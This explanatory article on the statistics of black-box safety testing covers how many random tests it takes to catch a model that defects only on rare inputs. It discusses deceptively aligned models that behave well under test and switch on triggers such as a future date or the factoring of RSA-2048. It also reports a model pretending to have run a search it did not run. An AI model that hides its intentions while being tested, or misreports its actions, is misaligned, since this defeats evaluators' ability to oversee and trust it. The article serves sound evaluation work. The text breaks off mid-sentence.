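# How many black-box tests it takes to find a model's rare defection inputs

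## What is a rare defection, and what can a black-box tester see?

Black-box testing of an AI model means giving it inputs and judging the outputs, without looking at how the model computes them. Developers do much of their pre-release safety testing this way, and it finds common faults quickly. A model that behaves well on almost every input but does serious harm on a small set of others is much harder to catch. The tester may never try an input from that set, and the test record then looks just like that of a model that would never do harm. The probability of this depends largely on how many inputs the tester can try, and parts of it can be calculated exactly.

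Jacob Hilton gave a simple example in *Low probability estimation* (2025), a talk on research at the Alignment Research Center. A model works out the current year from each input, perhaps from the dates on newspaper articles it is asked to read. It does exactly what its developers want if the year is earlier than 2032, and something completely different otherwise. A developer who runs it today on ordinary documents sees a well-behaved system, however carefully they read the outputs. Nobody today knows what a convincing document from 2032 looks like. The developer could change the dates on the articles, but Hilton doubts that this would work against a capable model, because doctored articles tend to contain inconsistencies, such as an unlikely president, from which the model could infer that it is being tested.

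### The model and its honest twin

A model M takes an input x and produces an output M(x). A judge, either a person or a program, decides whether the output is a defection, meaning the harmful behavior the tester is looking for. An input on which M defects is a defection input, and the set of all defection inputs is the defection region, S. In Hilton's example, S contains every input from which M infers that 2032 has arrived. A trigger is a feature of the input that makes M defect, which in this example is any sign that 2032 has arrived.

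These definitions don't depend on motive. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026), a preprint with nearly the same set-up, describes a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow. If the car drives dangerously in snow, snowy scenes are its defection region, and the arithmetic is the same as for a model that defects deliberately.

Two probabilities describe how often S comes up. The test rate, ε, is the probability that an input drawn from the tester's distribution lies in S. The deployment rate, δ, is the probability that an input in real use lies in S. The two rates can differ greatly. For a driver who lives in a snowy region, Srivastava puts δ at about 1 while ε stays small. In Hilton's example, both rates are close to zero today, but δ rises towards 1 when 2032 arrives, even though the model hasn't changed. A deployment rate therefore applies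 only to a particular period and group of users.

The honest twin is a hypothetical second model that gives the same outputs as M everywhere outside S and never defects. The tester has to decide whether the system being tested is M or, as they hope, the twin. They make m queries, each of which consists of giving the system one input and observing its output. Both models give the same output to a query outside S, but M defects on every query inside S and the twin does not, so the tester can tell them apart if and only if at least one query lands in S. The miss probability, η, is the chance that all m queries miss S when the system is M. For random tests, it can be calculated from ε and m alone.

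The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) compares a deceptive model with its "benign counterpart" in much the same way. It argues that catastrophic actions are too complicated for a system to take by accident, which is a reason to treat the counterpart's defection rate as practically zero. That seems right for the Center's example of an engineering assistant that proposes a doomsday device. It applies much less well to faults such as buggy code, because every real model sometimes makes them and a counterpart that never does is an idealisation. The two-hypothesis picture therefore fits better when the definition of a defection is more demanding.

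Whether a defection counts as rare depends on how many times the tester can run the model. In Hilton's example, the tester can run it a billion times. If the probability of defection is below one in a billion, there is a reasonable chance that every run comes out clean. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, add that the observed frequency is then almost always zero, which can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Such small probabilities matter partly because a system in use may handle far more inputs than it handled in training, so an event too rare to show up in any test can still happen. The inputs can also change after release, sometimes because a user is searching for the ones that cause harm.

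Language models usually sample their outputs at random, so the same input may produce a defection on one run and not on the next. The probability that a fixed input produces a defection is that input's elicitation probability. Hilton handles this randomness by counting the random bits as part of the input. S then consists of pairs, each an input together with a draw of random bits, and ε is the elicitation probability averaged over the tester's inputs. An input can also be very long. When a model browses the web or runs code, the input includes the documents and program results that come back along the way, as well as the model's own earlier outputs. Hilton agreed with a questioner that real threats would probably involve interactions of this kind, and called the ambition of covering them scary. The definitions used to count queries stay the same for these interactions, but each query takes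 much more compute.

### What the tester sees and chooses

A tester with black-box access sees only the model's outputs, not its weights (the numbers learned in training) or its internal activations (the intermediate values it computes to produce an output). Srivastava's black-box evaluator also has no access to the deployment distribution, which is realistic for any trigger that lies in the future.

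Hilton uses "black-box" more loosely, to include search methods that use gradients. Gradients measure how the output would shift under small changes to the input, and a tester needs the model's weights to compute them. Hilton conceded in the same talk that the division is somewhat arbitrary. Still, a search that succeeds with gradients does not show that outputs alone would have been enough.

A passive tester draws inputs independently from a fixed distribution, as when a developer samples ten thousand prompts from a benchmark. An adaptive tester chooses each input based on earlier answers and need not keep to a fixed distribution. Red teams, people or programs that try to provoke bad behaviour, usually work adaptively. The Alignment Research Center points out that one can also treat a red team as a process that produces inputs with some probability of success. On that view, even a skilled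 red team has something like a test rate, though it is higher than the rate for random sampling.

Earlier answers help an adaptive tester to the extent that outputs outside S hint at where S lies. If the model's answers begin to shift when half of a trigger is present, the tester can follow the shift. The honest twin would, by definition, show the same shift, so it does not prove that the model defects, but the tester can use it to choose the next query. An all-or-nothing trigger has no effect on the output unless the whole trigger is present.

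The basic counts assume a perfect judge, which recognises every defection and never raises a false alarm. This is generous. By default, the Center pictures the judge as a weaker but trusted AI system that has extra time to examine each proposed action and may question the stronger model about it. Such a judge might miss what is wrong with a cleverer system's plan, or might flag harmless plans so often that deceptive and benign models look alike. A judge can also be quite mechanical. Wu and Hilton give an example that would test for buggy code by passing the output to GPT-4, asking whether it contains bugs, and counting a final "yes" as the behaviour. It is still sensible to start with a perfect judge, because any limit on a tester with a perfect judge also applies to a tester with a worse one. Later counts relax the assumption.

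### Distance from a model that never defects

Computer scientists have studied a general form of this task since the 1990s under the name of property testing. A property, in this field, is a set of functions, for instance all the functions whose output never falls when an input rises. The tester can query an unknown function f and has to decide whether f belongs to the set, using far fewer queries than it would take to try every input. An exact decision is out of the question on those terms, so the requirement has a gap in it. As Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Testable Testing*, state the definition, the tester must with high probability accept every function that has the property, and must with high probability reject every function that is far from all those that have it. Far means further than a chosen tolerance, τ, where the distance between two functions under an input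 distribution D is the probability that they disagree:

dist(f, g) = Pr[f(x) ≠ g(x)], with x drawn from D.

For a function that lacks the property but lies within τ of it, either verdict is acceptable.

Here the property is "never defects" and D is the tester's own distribution. The honest twin has the property, and it differs from M on exactly the inputs in S, where M defects and the twin does not. The distance between them is therefore the probability that x lies in S, which is the test rate ε. Any function that never defects must differ from M on all of S, so none is closer to M than the twin.

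So a property test with tolerance τ guarantees nothing about a model whose test rate is below τ. If a tester sets τ at one in a thousand and the model defects on one test input in a million, the test may accept the model every time and still meet its specification. Acceptance supports the claim that the model is within τ of one that never defects, which is weaker than the claim most people would want from a safety test.

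The guarantee also applies only to the distribution used to measure distance. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron introduced testing under an arbitrary and unknown distribution in 1998, according to *Distribution-Free Proofs of Proximity* (2023). Such testing can take far more queries. Chen and colleagues give the example of testing whether a function of n bits is monotone, meaning that its output never falls when an input rises. This takes roughly √n queries if the tester can assume that all inputs are equally likely, but a number that grows exponentially with n if the tester can assume nothing about the distribution. Even in the second case, the tester receives a batch of samples from the relevant distribution and can also make queries of its own choosing, under the formal definition in *Active Property Testing* (2011). Someone who tests a model before release, for use in conditions that do not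 exist yet, has no such samples, so a verdict on ε does not settle δ.

### Too few queries, or too much computation

A tester can fail because they made too few queries. If the tester knows nothing that distinguishes inputs in S from other inputs, and none of the m queries lands in S, then the honest twin would have given the same answers. A faster computer wouldn't help, because there is no difference in the answers to find. Theorists call this kind of limit information-theoretic.

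A tester can also fail for lack of computing power, even with a precise description of the input that would settle the question. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. A hash function scrambles data into a string of fixed length. It is quick to compute, but no one knows a feasible way to reverse it. If one particular output string counts as the defection, no real computer could find an input that produces it. Unlimited computing power would solve this problem without any extra queries, but it would not help a tester who doesn't know what distinguishes S. Wu and Hilton add that the string's probability is still easy to estimate by treating the hash as random, so the difficulty of finding a defection input is separate from the difficulty of estimating how common such inputs are.

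Srivastava proves both query limits and a computational limit. The query limits hold no matter how much computing power the tester has, but the computational limit rests on standard cryptographic assumptions that nobody has proved.

Hilton's 2032 model fits neither description neatly. A tester could guess the trigger and state it in one sentence, and writing the document may not take much computation, but the tester lacks knowledge of the world in 2032. The Alignment Research Center concedes a similar gap in its own proposals: if a deceptive model can foresee an input that would give it a good opportunity, and the testers don't know of that input or can't produce it, they won't discover what the model would do there.

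### Where the question came from

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the worry in this form to AI safety research in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They considered a trained system that pursues a different objective from the one its developers trained it for, and that can represent the fact that training will modify it if it scores badly. Such a system has a reason to score well for the time being. They called this hypothetical condition "deceptive alignment" and the later switch to the system's own objective "defection".

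In their toy example, an agent moves on a small grid. The developers want it to go to corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B. It will make five runs, and the developers can modify it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B at once, they correct it and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. This agent therefore behaves well under test, and that behaviour is no evidence of what it will do in the remaining runs.

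Hubinger and colleagues then asked how such a system could tell that the threat of modification has passed. The signals they listed include differences between a simulation and the real world, and the appearance of a result that is very hard to compute during training but that someone will probably compute later, such as the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number published as a challenge to code-breakers. They also noted that a system might wait for opportunities so exceptional that they are unlikely to come up in training, or might defect at random with some probability. Neither strategy requires a detectable difference between training and use.

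The Alignment Research Center framed this as a question about probabilities in September 2024. It argued that even a very accurate deceptive model would sometimes mistake a test for real deployment, and so would defect during testing at a rate that is small but higher than its benign counterpart's. That rate might be far too low for a red team to find even one example. The Center therefore looked for ways to estimate the rate from the model's internals, and Wu and Hilton published experiments on small language models in October 2024.

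None of this shows that ordinary training produces models with the dangerous kind of defection region. Srivastava's proofs concern deliberately constructed worst cases, and the preprint states that its bounds do not imply that typical trained models behave this way.

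## How many random tests does it take to see one defection?

The simplest case is a passive tester with a perfect judge. Each test lands in the defection region S with probability ε and misses it with probability 1 − ε. Because the tests are independent, these probabilities multiply, and the chance that all m tests miss is

η = (1 − ε)^m.

If ε is one in a thousand, there is about a 90% chance that a hundred random tests all miss, and about a 37% chance that a thousand all miss.

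The formula applies to any search for a rare event by independent trials. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) uses it for programs that language models write to simulate a game. If a random trial uses a particular rule with probability r, then the probability that none of N trials uses it is (1 − r)^N. If none does, a mistake in how the program handles that rule goes unnoticed.

The average wait for the first defection, W, is 1/ε tests. The tester always makes the first test, and with probability 1 − ε it finds no defection and the average remaining wait is still W. So W = 1 + (1 − ε)W, which gives W = 1/ε. This average is a poor guide to how many tests to plan for, because a few very long waits pull it up. A tester who stops after 1/ε tests still has about a 37% chance of having seen no defections.

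To keep the miss probability at or below a chosen η, the tester needs

m ≥ ln η / ln(1 − ε),

which is close to ln(1/η)/ε when ε is small. For a 95% chance of seeing a defection, η is 0.05 and ln(1/η) is almost exactly 3, so the tester needs about 3/ε tests.

| Test rate ε | Average wait | Tests for a 95% chance | Tests for a 99% chance | Time for 95% at one test per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
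| One in a thousand | 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 50 minutes |
| One in a million | 1 million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million | 35 days |
| One in a billion | 1 billion | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion | 95 years |

(Srivastava gives 2,996 for the first row because he uses the approximation.) Going from 95% to 99% confidence takes only about 50% more tests, but every tenfold fall in the defection rate ε multiplies the number of tests by ten.

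Another way to plan a test is to calculate how many defections it should produce. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that the expected number among N independent samples is N times the defection rate. A 95% chance of seeing at least one defection therefore requires enough samples to produce about three on average. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replay the openings of real conversations to a model before its release. They warn that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear among 1 million simulated ones. The expected number of failures is then 0.1, well short of three, and the chance of seeing any is just under 10%.

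Estimating a failure rate takes many more tests than seeing one failure. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about 10 million samples. About 300,000 samples would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure.

### Why a cleverer analysis of the answers does not help

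A tester might hope to do better by studying the same answers more closely, perhaps by looking for odd phrasing or by running a statistical test on all m outputs at once. Srivastava's proof rules this out for random tests. It uses a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, called the total variation distance. For distributions P and Q, this is the largest gap between the probabilities that they assign to the same event:

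TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same outcome.

Let P be the distribution of test records when the system is the defecting model M, and Q the distribution when it is the honest twin. Any decision rule chooses a set A of records on which the tester declares the system to be M. The tester then mistakes the twin for M with probability Q(A), and M for the twin with probability 1 − P(A). These error rates sum to 1 − (P(A) − Q(A)), which is at least 1 − TV(P, Q). If M and the twin are equally likely beforehand, the probability of a wrong verdict is half that sum, so it is at least (1 − TV(P, Q))/2.

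Srivastava next shows that P and Q are close by using a coupling, which runs two random processes together while each keeps its own distribution. An event can happen in one process and not the other only if their outcomes differ, so the total variation distance between P and Q is at most the probability that the coupled outcomes differ.

Here the coupling is to draw one input and give it to both M and the twin, with the same random bits if they sample their outputs. Their answers differ only if the input lies in S, so the distance for one test is at most ε. If both systems receive the same m inputs, their records are identical unless at least one input lies in S, which has probability 1 − (1 − ε)^m. The distance between the full records is at most that, and even the best decision rule gives a wrong verdict with probability at least

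½ (1 − ε)^m.

The obvious rule achieves this. A tester who declares the system to be M only after seeing a defection never mistakes the twin for M, but misses M with probability (1 − ε)^m. With 10,000 tests and an ε of one in a million, this tester is wrong 49.5% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. No other analysis of the same test results can do better.

### Judges that miss defections

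Real judges miss some defections. If a judge recognises only a share r of them, each test reveals one with probability rε, and the tester needs 1/r times as many tests. A judge that catches half of all defections therefore doubles every count in the table. Srivastava also covers the case where M's outputs on defection inputs only partly differ from the twin's. If the total variation distance between the two models' output distributions is c on each of these inputs, the one-test distance is at most cε, and cε replaces ε in the bound for passive tests.

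This assumes that the misses are spread evenly over S. If a judge always overlooks one kind of defection, more tests won't reveal it. *UDHRBench* (2026) compared language-model judges with human labels on human-rights questions and found uneven errors of this sort. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers. Fanar's ratio of misses to false flags ranged from 5:1 to 20:1, depending on the prompt. One judge's safety filter disproportionately blocked it from assessing violations.

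A tester can allow for r only after measuring it on known defections. According to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), 100 real violations are enough to measure a judge's catch rate to within about ten percentage points, even if the judge catches only half of them. Collecting 100 defections by random testing would take 100 million tests on average if ε is one in a million. The usual alternative is to write artificial examples. MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, did this for 21 judges that each look for one type of fault. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judges caught every one of the 12 to 79 severe cases written for each of them. With only 12 cases, a perfect score is still consistent with a judge that catches about 74%. The cases were also deliberately unambiguous,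 so a defection that a capable model tried to disguise would probably be harder to catch.

### Judges that raise false alarms

False alarms are usually a bigger problem than misses when defections are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) works out their effect at Pinterest, which uses a language model to label content that breaks its policies. If 0.1% of views involve a violation and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of all flags are false. If only one view in a million involved a violation, the same labeller would produce about a thousand false flags for every correct one.

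Let b be the rate at which the judge flags the honest twin's outputs. These flags may occur because the judge misreads good answers or because honest models sometimes make the mistake in question. Suppose all these flags fall outside S and the judge catches every defection. It then flags the twin at rate b and M at rate b + ε. A single flag no longer shows that M defects, so the tester has to count flags and decide whether there are too many for an honest model.

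After m tests, the twin will have produced about mb flags, give or take a standard deviation of √(mb(1 − b)). M's defections add about mε. The surplus grows in proportion to m and the chance variation only in proportion to √m, so with enough tests the surplus stands out. For a 5% chance of each kind of error, the cut-off has to lie 1.645 standard deviations above the twin's expected count and the same distance below M's. The surplus must therefore be about 3.29 standard deviations, which gives

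m ≈ 10.8 × b(1 − b)/ε².

Suppose M defects on 1 in 10,000 inputs (ε = 0.0001) and the false alarm rate is 1% (b = 0.01). Without false alarms, about 30,000 tests would give a 95% chance of seeing a defection. With false alarms, those tests produce about 300 false flags, with a standard deviation of about 17, and only three real ones. The tester needs about 10.7 million tests, roughly 360 times as many, to distinguish M from its twin that never defects. In that many tests, the twin would produce about 107,000 flags, with a standard deviation of about 326, and M's defections would add about 1,070 more.

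Other ways of analysing the flags could improve on this count by at most a constant factor. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains that telling two known distributions apart takes on the order of 1/h² independent samples, where h is the Hellinger distance between them. The square of h is, up to a constant factor, the sum of (√p − √q)² over all outcomes, where p and q are the probabilities that the two distributions give to an outcome. When the only outcomes are "flagged" and "not flagged", this sum is about ε if b is zero, and about ε²/(4b) if b is small but much larger than ε. The number of tests needed therefore rises from order 1/ε to order b/ε², and the change begins when b is about as large as ε. These results treat the two kinds of error alike. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) derives a formula that allows different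 error rates, which suits a tester who would much rather accuse an honest model than clear a defecting one.

All of this assumes that the tester sees only whether the judge flagged an output, but in practice they can also read the output. If the 300 false flags in the example are the judge's mistakes, a careful person could read all 303 flagged outputs and pick out the three defections, and 30,000 tests would again be enough. In a system described by Rohlfs and colleagues, judges flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second model did not confirm 94% of them. The company then chose a judge model for each fault, rewrote the instructions so that borderline cases passed, and in most cases required several runs of the same judge to agree before raising a flag. On a set of 2,482 artificial cases, the old system found 24 real failures among 4,002 flags, and the new one found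 43 among 88.

Rereading an output doesn't help the tester identify a defection if honest models produce the same output. For example, a deliberate bug in code may be identical to an honest one, so the tester has to go back to counting bugs.

The tester also has to know b very accurately. In the example, b is 1% and the surplus is a hundredth of that, so a small error in b would hide the surplus or create a false one. Judges' error rates vary much more than that. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tested a judge that looks for safety violations by AI agents with memory. The judge raised 2 false alarms in 186 cases on one dataset, 52 in 417 on another and 58 in 252 on a third. At MagicSchool, an upgrade to one judge's underlying model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the product being judged hadn't become less accurate. Human checks can correct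 for these errors. But when b comes from an honest model's own mistakes, the tester can't measure it, because the honest twin doesn't exist.

### Defection at random

A model might have no trigger and defect now and then on ordinary inputs. The test rate ε is still the average of the elicitation probability p(x) over the tester's inputs, which is how Kim and colleagues define a language model's failure rate. If the tester draws a fresh input for each test, the number of tests needed depends only on this average. A model that always defects on one input in a million and a model that defects with probability one in a million on every input both take about 3 million tests.

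Running each input several times works as well as trying new inputs against the model that defects at random, because every run is a new chance to see a defection, but it wastes tests against the model with a trigger. If ε is one in a thousand and the tester runs 3,000 different inputs once each, the chance of missing the defection is about 5% for either model. If the tester instead runs 300 inputs ten times each, that chance rises to 74% for the model with a fixed trigger. Whatever the pattern of p(x), new inputs are never worse on average than repeated ones. This is because (1 − p)^k, the chance of seeing no defection in k runs of one input, is a convex function of p, so its average over inputs is at least as high as its value at the average p.

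Kim and colleagues found that some failures do cluster in this way. They varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems and looked at which versions the models got wrong. For one problem, about 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. They counted a failure only when most of several runs gave a wrong answer, which filters out random slips and makes the clusters sharper. The clustering is still a reason to test many different inputs rather than run a few inputs many times. Similarly, if a benchmark has 10,000 prompts built from 100 templates, and a defection depends on the template, the tester has run closer to 100 independent tests than 10,000.

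### Several separate regions

A model may also have several unrelated triggers. Suppose that S consists of K separate regions, each with test rate ε. All m tests miss a given region with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance of missing at least one of the K regions is no more than the sum of these, K e^(−εm), so the tester can keep it below η with

m = (ln K + ln(1/η))/ε

tests. With 100 regions of one in a million each, the first defection takes only 10,000 tests on average, because the rates add up to one in ten thousand. After 30,000 tests, the tester has very probably seen a defection but has found, on average, only three of the 100 regions. A 95% chance of seeing all of them takes about 7.6 million tests. The last region alone takes a million on average. A developer who finds one region and fixes it has reduced the overall rate by just 1%.

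The tester usually won't know K, but the number of tests grows only logarithmically with it. Going from 100 regions to 10,000 with the same ε raises the number from 7.6 million to about 12 million. If the regions have different rates, the number of tests depends mostly on the rarest ones.

Williams and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they searched a sample of about 700,000 items for new kinds of misalignment in ChatGPT traffic after the release of GPT-5.4. They assumed that their audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, or 0.5% for each. On these assumptions, the lowest rate they could reliably detect was about 2.9 in 100,000, or 20 expected appearances in the sample. If there had been only one kind to find and one appearance had been enough, they could have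 detected a rate of about 0.4 in 100,000. Allowing for ten kinds would raise that only to about 0.8 in 100,000, so most of the increase comes from needing ten appearances.

The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour, and its ability to notice one after ten occurrences is still largely an assumption. The supporting evidence is a retrospective test in which the method would have caught "calculator hacking", where GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour.

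## What does a clean test record entitle a tester to believe?

Suppose a tester has run m random tests with a perfect judge and seen no defections. The miss probability, (1 − ε)^m, is the chance of this result for a given test rate ε. But the tester doesn't know ε and has to infer it from the result.

One way to interpret a clean record is to find the defection rates that would make it unlikely. Since it takes about 3/ε tests to have a 95% chance of seeing a defection at rate ε, m tests have less than a 5% chance of all being clean if ε is above about 3/m. So after m clean tests, 3/m is an approximate 95% upper confidence bound on the rate, which statisticians call the rule of three. Ten thousand clean tests give a bound of 3 in 10,000. A heavily used model could still do a lot of harm at that rate. Over a billion inputs from the same distribution, a model with a rate just under the bound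 would defect almost 300,000 times.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that the 95% describes the test, meaning that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound. Suppose a tester picks a model at random from a batch of 100, of which 99 defect on one input in a thousand and one never defects. After 3,000 clean tests, the rule of three gives a bound of one in a thousand, but there is still an 83% chance that the model is one of the 99, because they made up so much of the batch.

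### How a clean record changes the odds

To get a probability that the model defects, the tester has to start with one. Suppose they consider only two possibilities, that the model defects at rate ε and that it is the honest twin. The twin always produces a clean record, so Bayes' rule simply multiplies the odds of defection by the miss probability:

odds of defecting after the tests = odds before × (1 − ε)^m.

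For example, a tester might start with a 10% probability that the model defects, or odds of 1 to 9, and run 10,000 clean tests. If ε is one in a thousand, the odds shrink by a factor of about 22,000, and the probability falls to about one in 200,000. If ε is one in a million, the odds shrink by only 1%, and the probability falls to 9.9%. Lowering it to 1% would take about 2.4 million clean tests.

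In practice the tester will consider several values of ε, so the next table splits the same 10% equally among four possible rates.

| Possibility | Before testing | After 10,000 clean tests | After 1 million clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never defects | 90% | 94.1% | 99.0% |
| Defects on one in 1,000 | 2.5% | 0.0001% | practically 0 |
| Defects on one in 10,000 | 2.5% | 0.96% | practically 0 |
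| Defects on one in 100,000 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 0.0001% |
| Defects on one in a million | 2.5% | 2.6% | 1.0% |

After 10,000 clean tests, the tester should be more confident that the model is honest and that, if it does defect, it does so rarely. The probability of a one-in-a-million rate has gone up slightly, because the tests have nearly eliminated the highest rate and its lost probability is spread over the remaining possibilities. Rates of one in 100,000 or lower made up half of the probability of defection before the tests and make up 84% of it afterward.

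This is much more reassuring to a tester worried about many small harms than to one worried about a single catastrophe in a billion uses. The chance that the next input produces a defection has fallen from about 28 in a million to 1.2 in a million. But any of the four rates would almost certainly produce a catastrophe in a billion uses, and their total probability has only fallen from 10% to 5.9%.

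The result also depends on how the tester spreads their initial belief across the possible defection rates. A tester who doesn't want to choose might treat every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After m clean tests, the chance that the next one shows a defection is then 1/(m + 2), a formula Laplace derived in the eighteenth century, and there is a 95% probability that the rate is below about 3/m. But this is an odd starting belief for a model that seems to behave well, because it means that, before any testing, there is a 99% chance that the model defects on more than one input in a hundred and no chance that it never defects. It also implies that after m clean tests, the chance of another m clean tests is only about 50%.

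### Choosing a model because it passed

Developers often test many versions of a model and release one that passes. This weakens the evidence, because with enough versions a bad one may pass by luck. Learning theory has a standard bound for the problem. Let H be a finite set of candidate models, and |H| the number of candidates in it. As with finding K separate defection regions, the tester adds up the chances of several separate misses, here one for each candidate with a rate above ε. To keep the chance that any of them passes at or below η, the tester needs

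m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/η)).

With that many tests, there is a probability of at least 1 − η that every candidate with a rate above ε fails at least one.

For 1,000 candidates, ruling out defection rates above one in a thousand with 95% confidence takes about 9,900 tests, only about three times the 3,000 needed for a single model. The bound does not cover candidates with lower rates, however. A model that defects on one input in 100,000 has a 91% chance of passing all 9,900 tests.

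A tester needs many more tests if developers train the model on the test inputs, because H then has to include every model that the training might have produced. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so by the formula it would take about 11 trillion tests to rule out defection rates above one in a thousand. This figure is very pessimistic, because real training can't reach most of those settings. Developers can avoid the problem by drawing new test inputs after training has finished, when only one candidate model is left. They also need new inputs after retraining a model on a defection they found, since a clean result on the old tests may only mean that the model has learned those inputs.

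### Aircraft software and ultra-high reliability

Engineers faced these limits decades ago, when computers took over jobs in which a failure could kill people. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that some safety-critical systems had to have a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes three billion hours of operation without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system or 340 years for a thousand copies running at once.

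In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods could not measure reliability at the levels such software needs. They also examined alternatives, including reliability growth models, which use the record of failures and repairs during development to predict how reliable the software has become. They found that these models still required too much testing.

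The other option was fault-tolerant software, in which several teams write separate versions of a program so that if one version fails, another can still give the right result. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, independently, they should fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli identify independence as the key assumption, and it is very hard to check by testing. If the versions actually failed together once in 100 million hours, the pair would fail a hundred times as often as calculated, but finding this out would take hundreds of millions of hours of testing.

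Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, distinguished between building an ultra-reliable system and demonstrating its reliability. They thought requirements more often exceeded what engineers could demonstrate than what they could build. An aircraft computer, for example, might well meet its target without anyone being able to show it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the later international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

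### What driverless cars have shown since 2016

Driverless cars are a rare case where someone calculated how much testing was needed and a company later came close to doing it. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, started from the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars kill no more often than this, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to do that. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. At the time, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously.

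That project became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Three months earlier, Waymo (2026) put the total at a little over 220 million. At that pace, it would have passed 275 million in early July.

The mileage supports strong claims about failures that happen fairly often. Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than the company's benchmark for human drivers in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The second figure corresponds to about three crashes where the benchmark predicts 58, a gap far too large to be chance. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) provides some independent support. It analysed about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes. These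 results roughly match Kalra and Paddock's prediction that a few million miles would be enough for injuries.

Waymo says it hasn't yet driven enough miles to detect a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes, so it doesn't report them separately. If there had been no deaths, 271.3 million miles would give a 95% upper bound of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. But the record isn't clean. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a fatal crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled. *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (CBS News, August 2026) reports another death, in Dallas.

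Neither account suggests that the Waymo caused the death, so whether these deaths count as failures depends on how failure is defined. The American death rate includes deaths regardless of fault, which is a reason to count them when comparing with it. Counting one death raises the required mileage from 275 million to about 435 million, and counting two raises it to about 578 million. A tester who decides which events count only after seeing them can easily convince themselves that the record is clean.

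Two other features of Waymo's data matter for AI models more generally. The company combines miles driven by many software releases, because splitting them up would leave too few for each. The total is therefore weaker evidence about the newest release than the same number of miles driven by that release alone. Waymo's cities also get very little snow, so the record gives almost no evidence about driving in snow, however many miles it covers. Waymo uses a safety case to approve a release, rather than relying on road mileage. A safety case is a structured argument that combines test results with evidence about how the system works and how engineers checked it.

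### Evidence from outside the tests

Engineers have long used other kinds of evidence to make up for the shortage of test data. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue for designing systems that people can analyse, with few interacting components and simple relations between their failures. Developers can also point to careful working methods or to the record of similar systems. Such evidence is hard to quantify. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, listed "injecting some rigour" into the use of evidence about process as a research priority.

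Conservative Bayesian inference, developed by Peter Bishop, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others, uses such evidence without claiming to know too much. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of an assessor who is 80% confident that a failure rate is below one in a thousand. This leaves open how the 80% is spread over the rates below one in a thousand, and how the other 20% is spread over the rates above. The method fills these gaps in whichever way leads to the least favourable conclusion.

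For a clean record, the least favourable choice is easy to find. Suppose the tester believes with probability θ that the rate is at most g, and wants to show that it is no higher than some larger value p. The worst case puts all of θ exactly at g, because a clean record is less likely there than at any lower rate. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p, because among the unacceptable rates those are the most likely to produce a clean record. After m clean tests, the odds that the rate is acceptable are then

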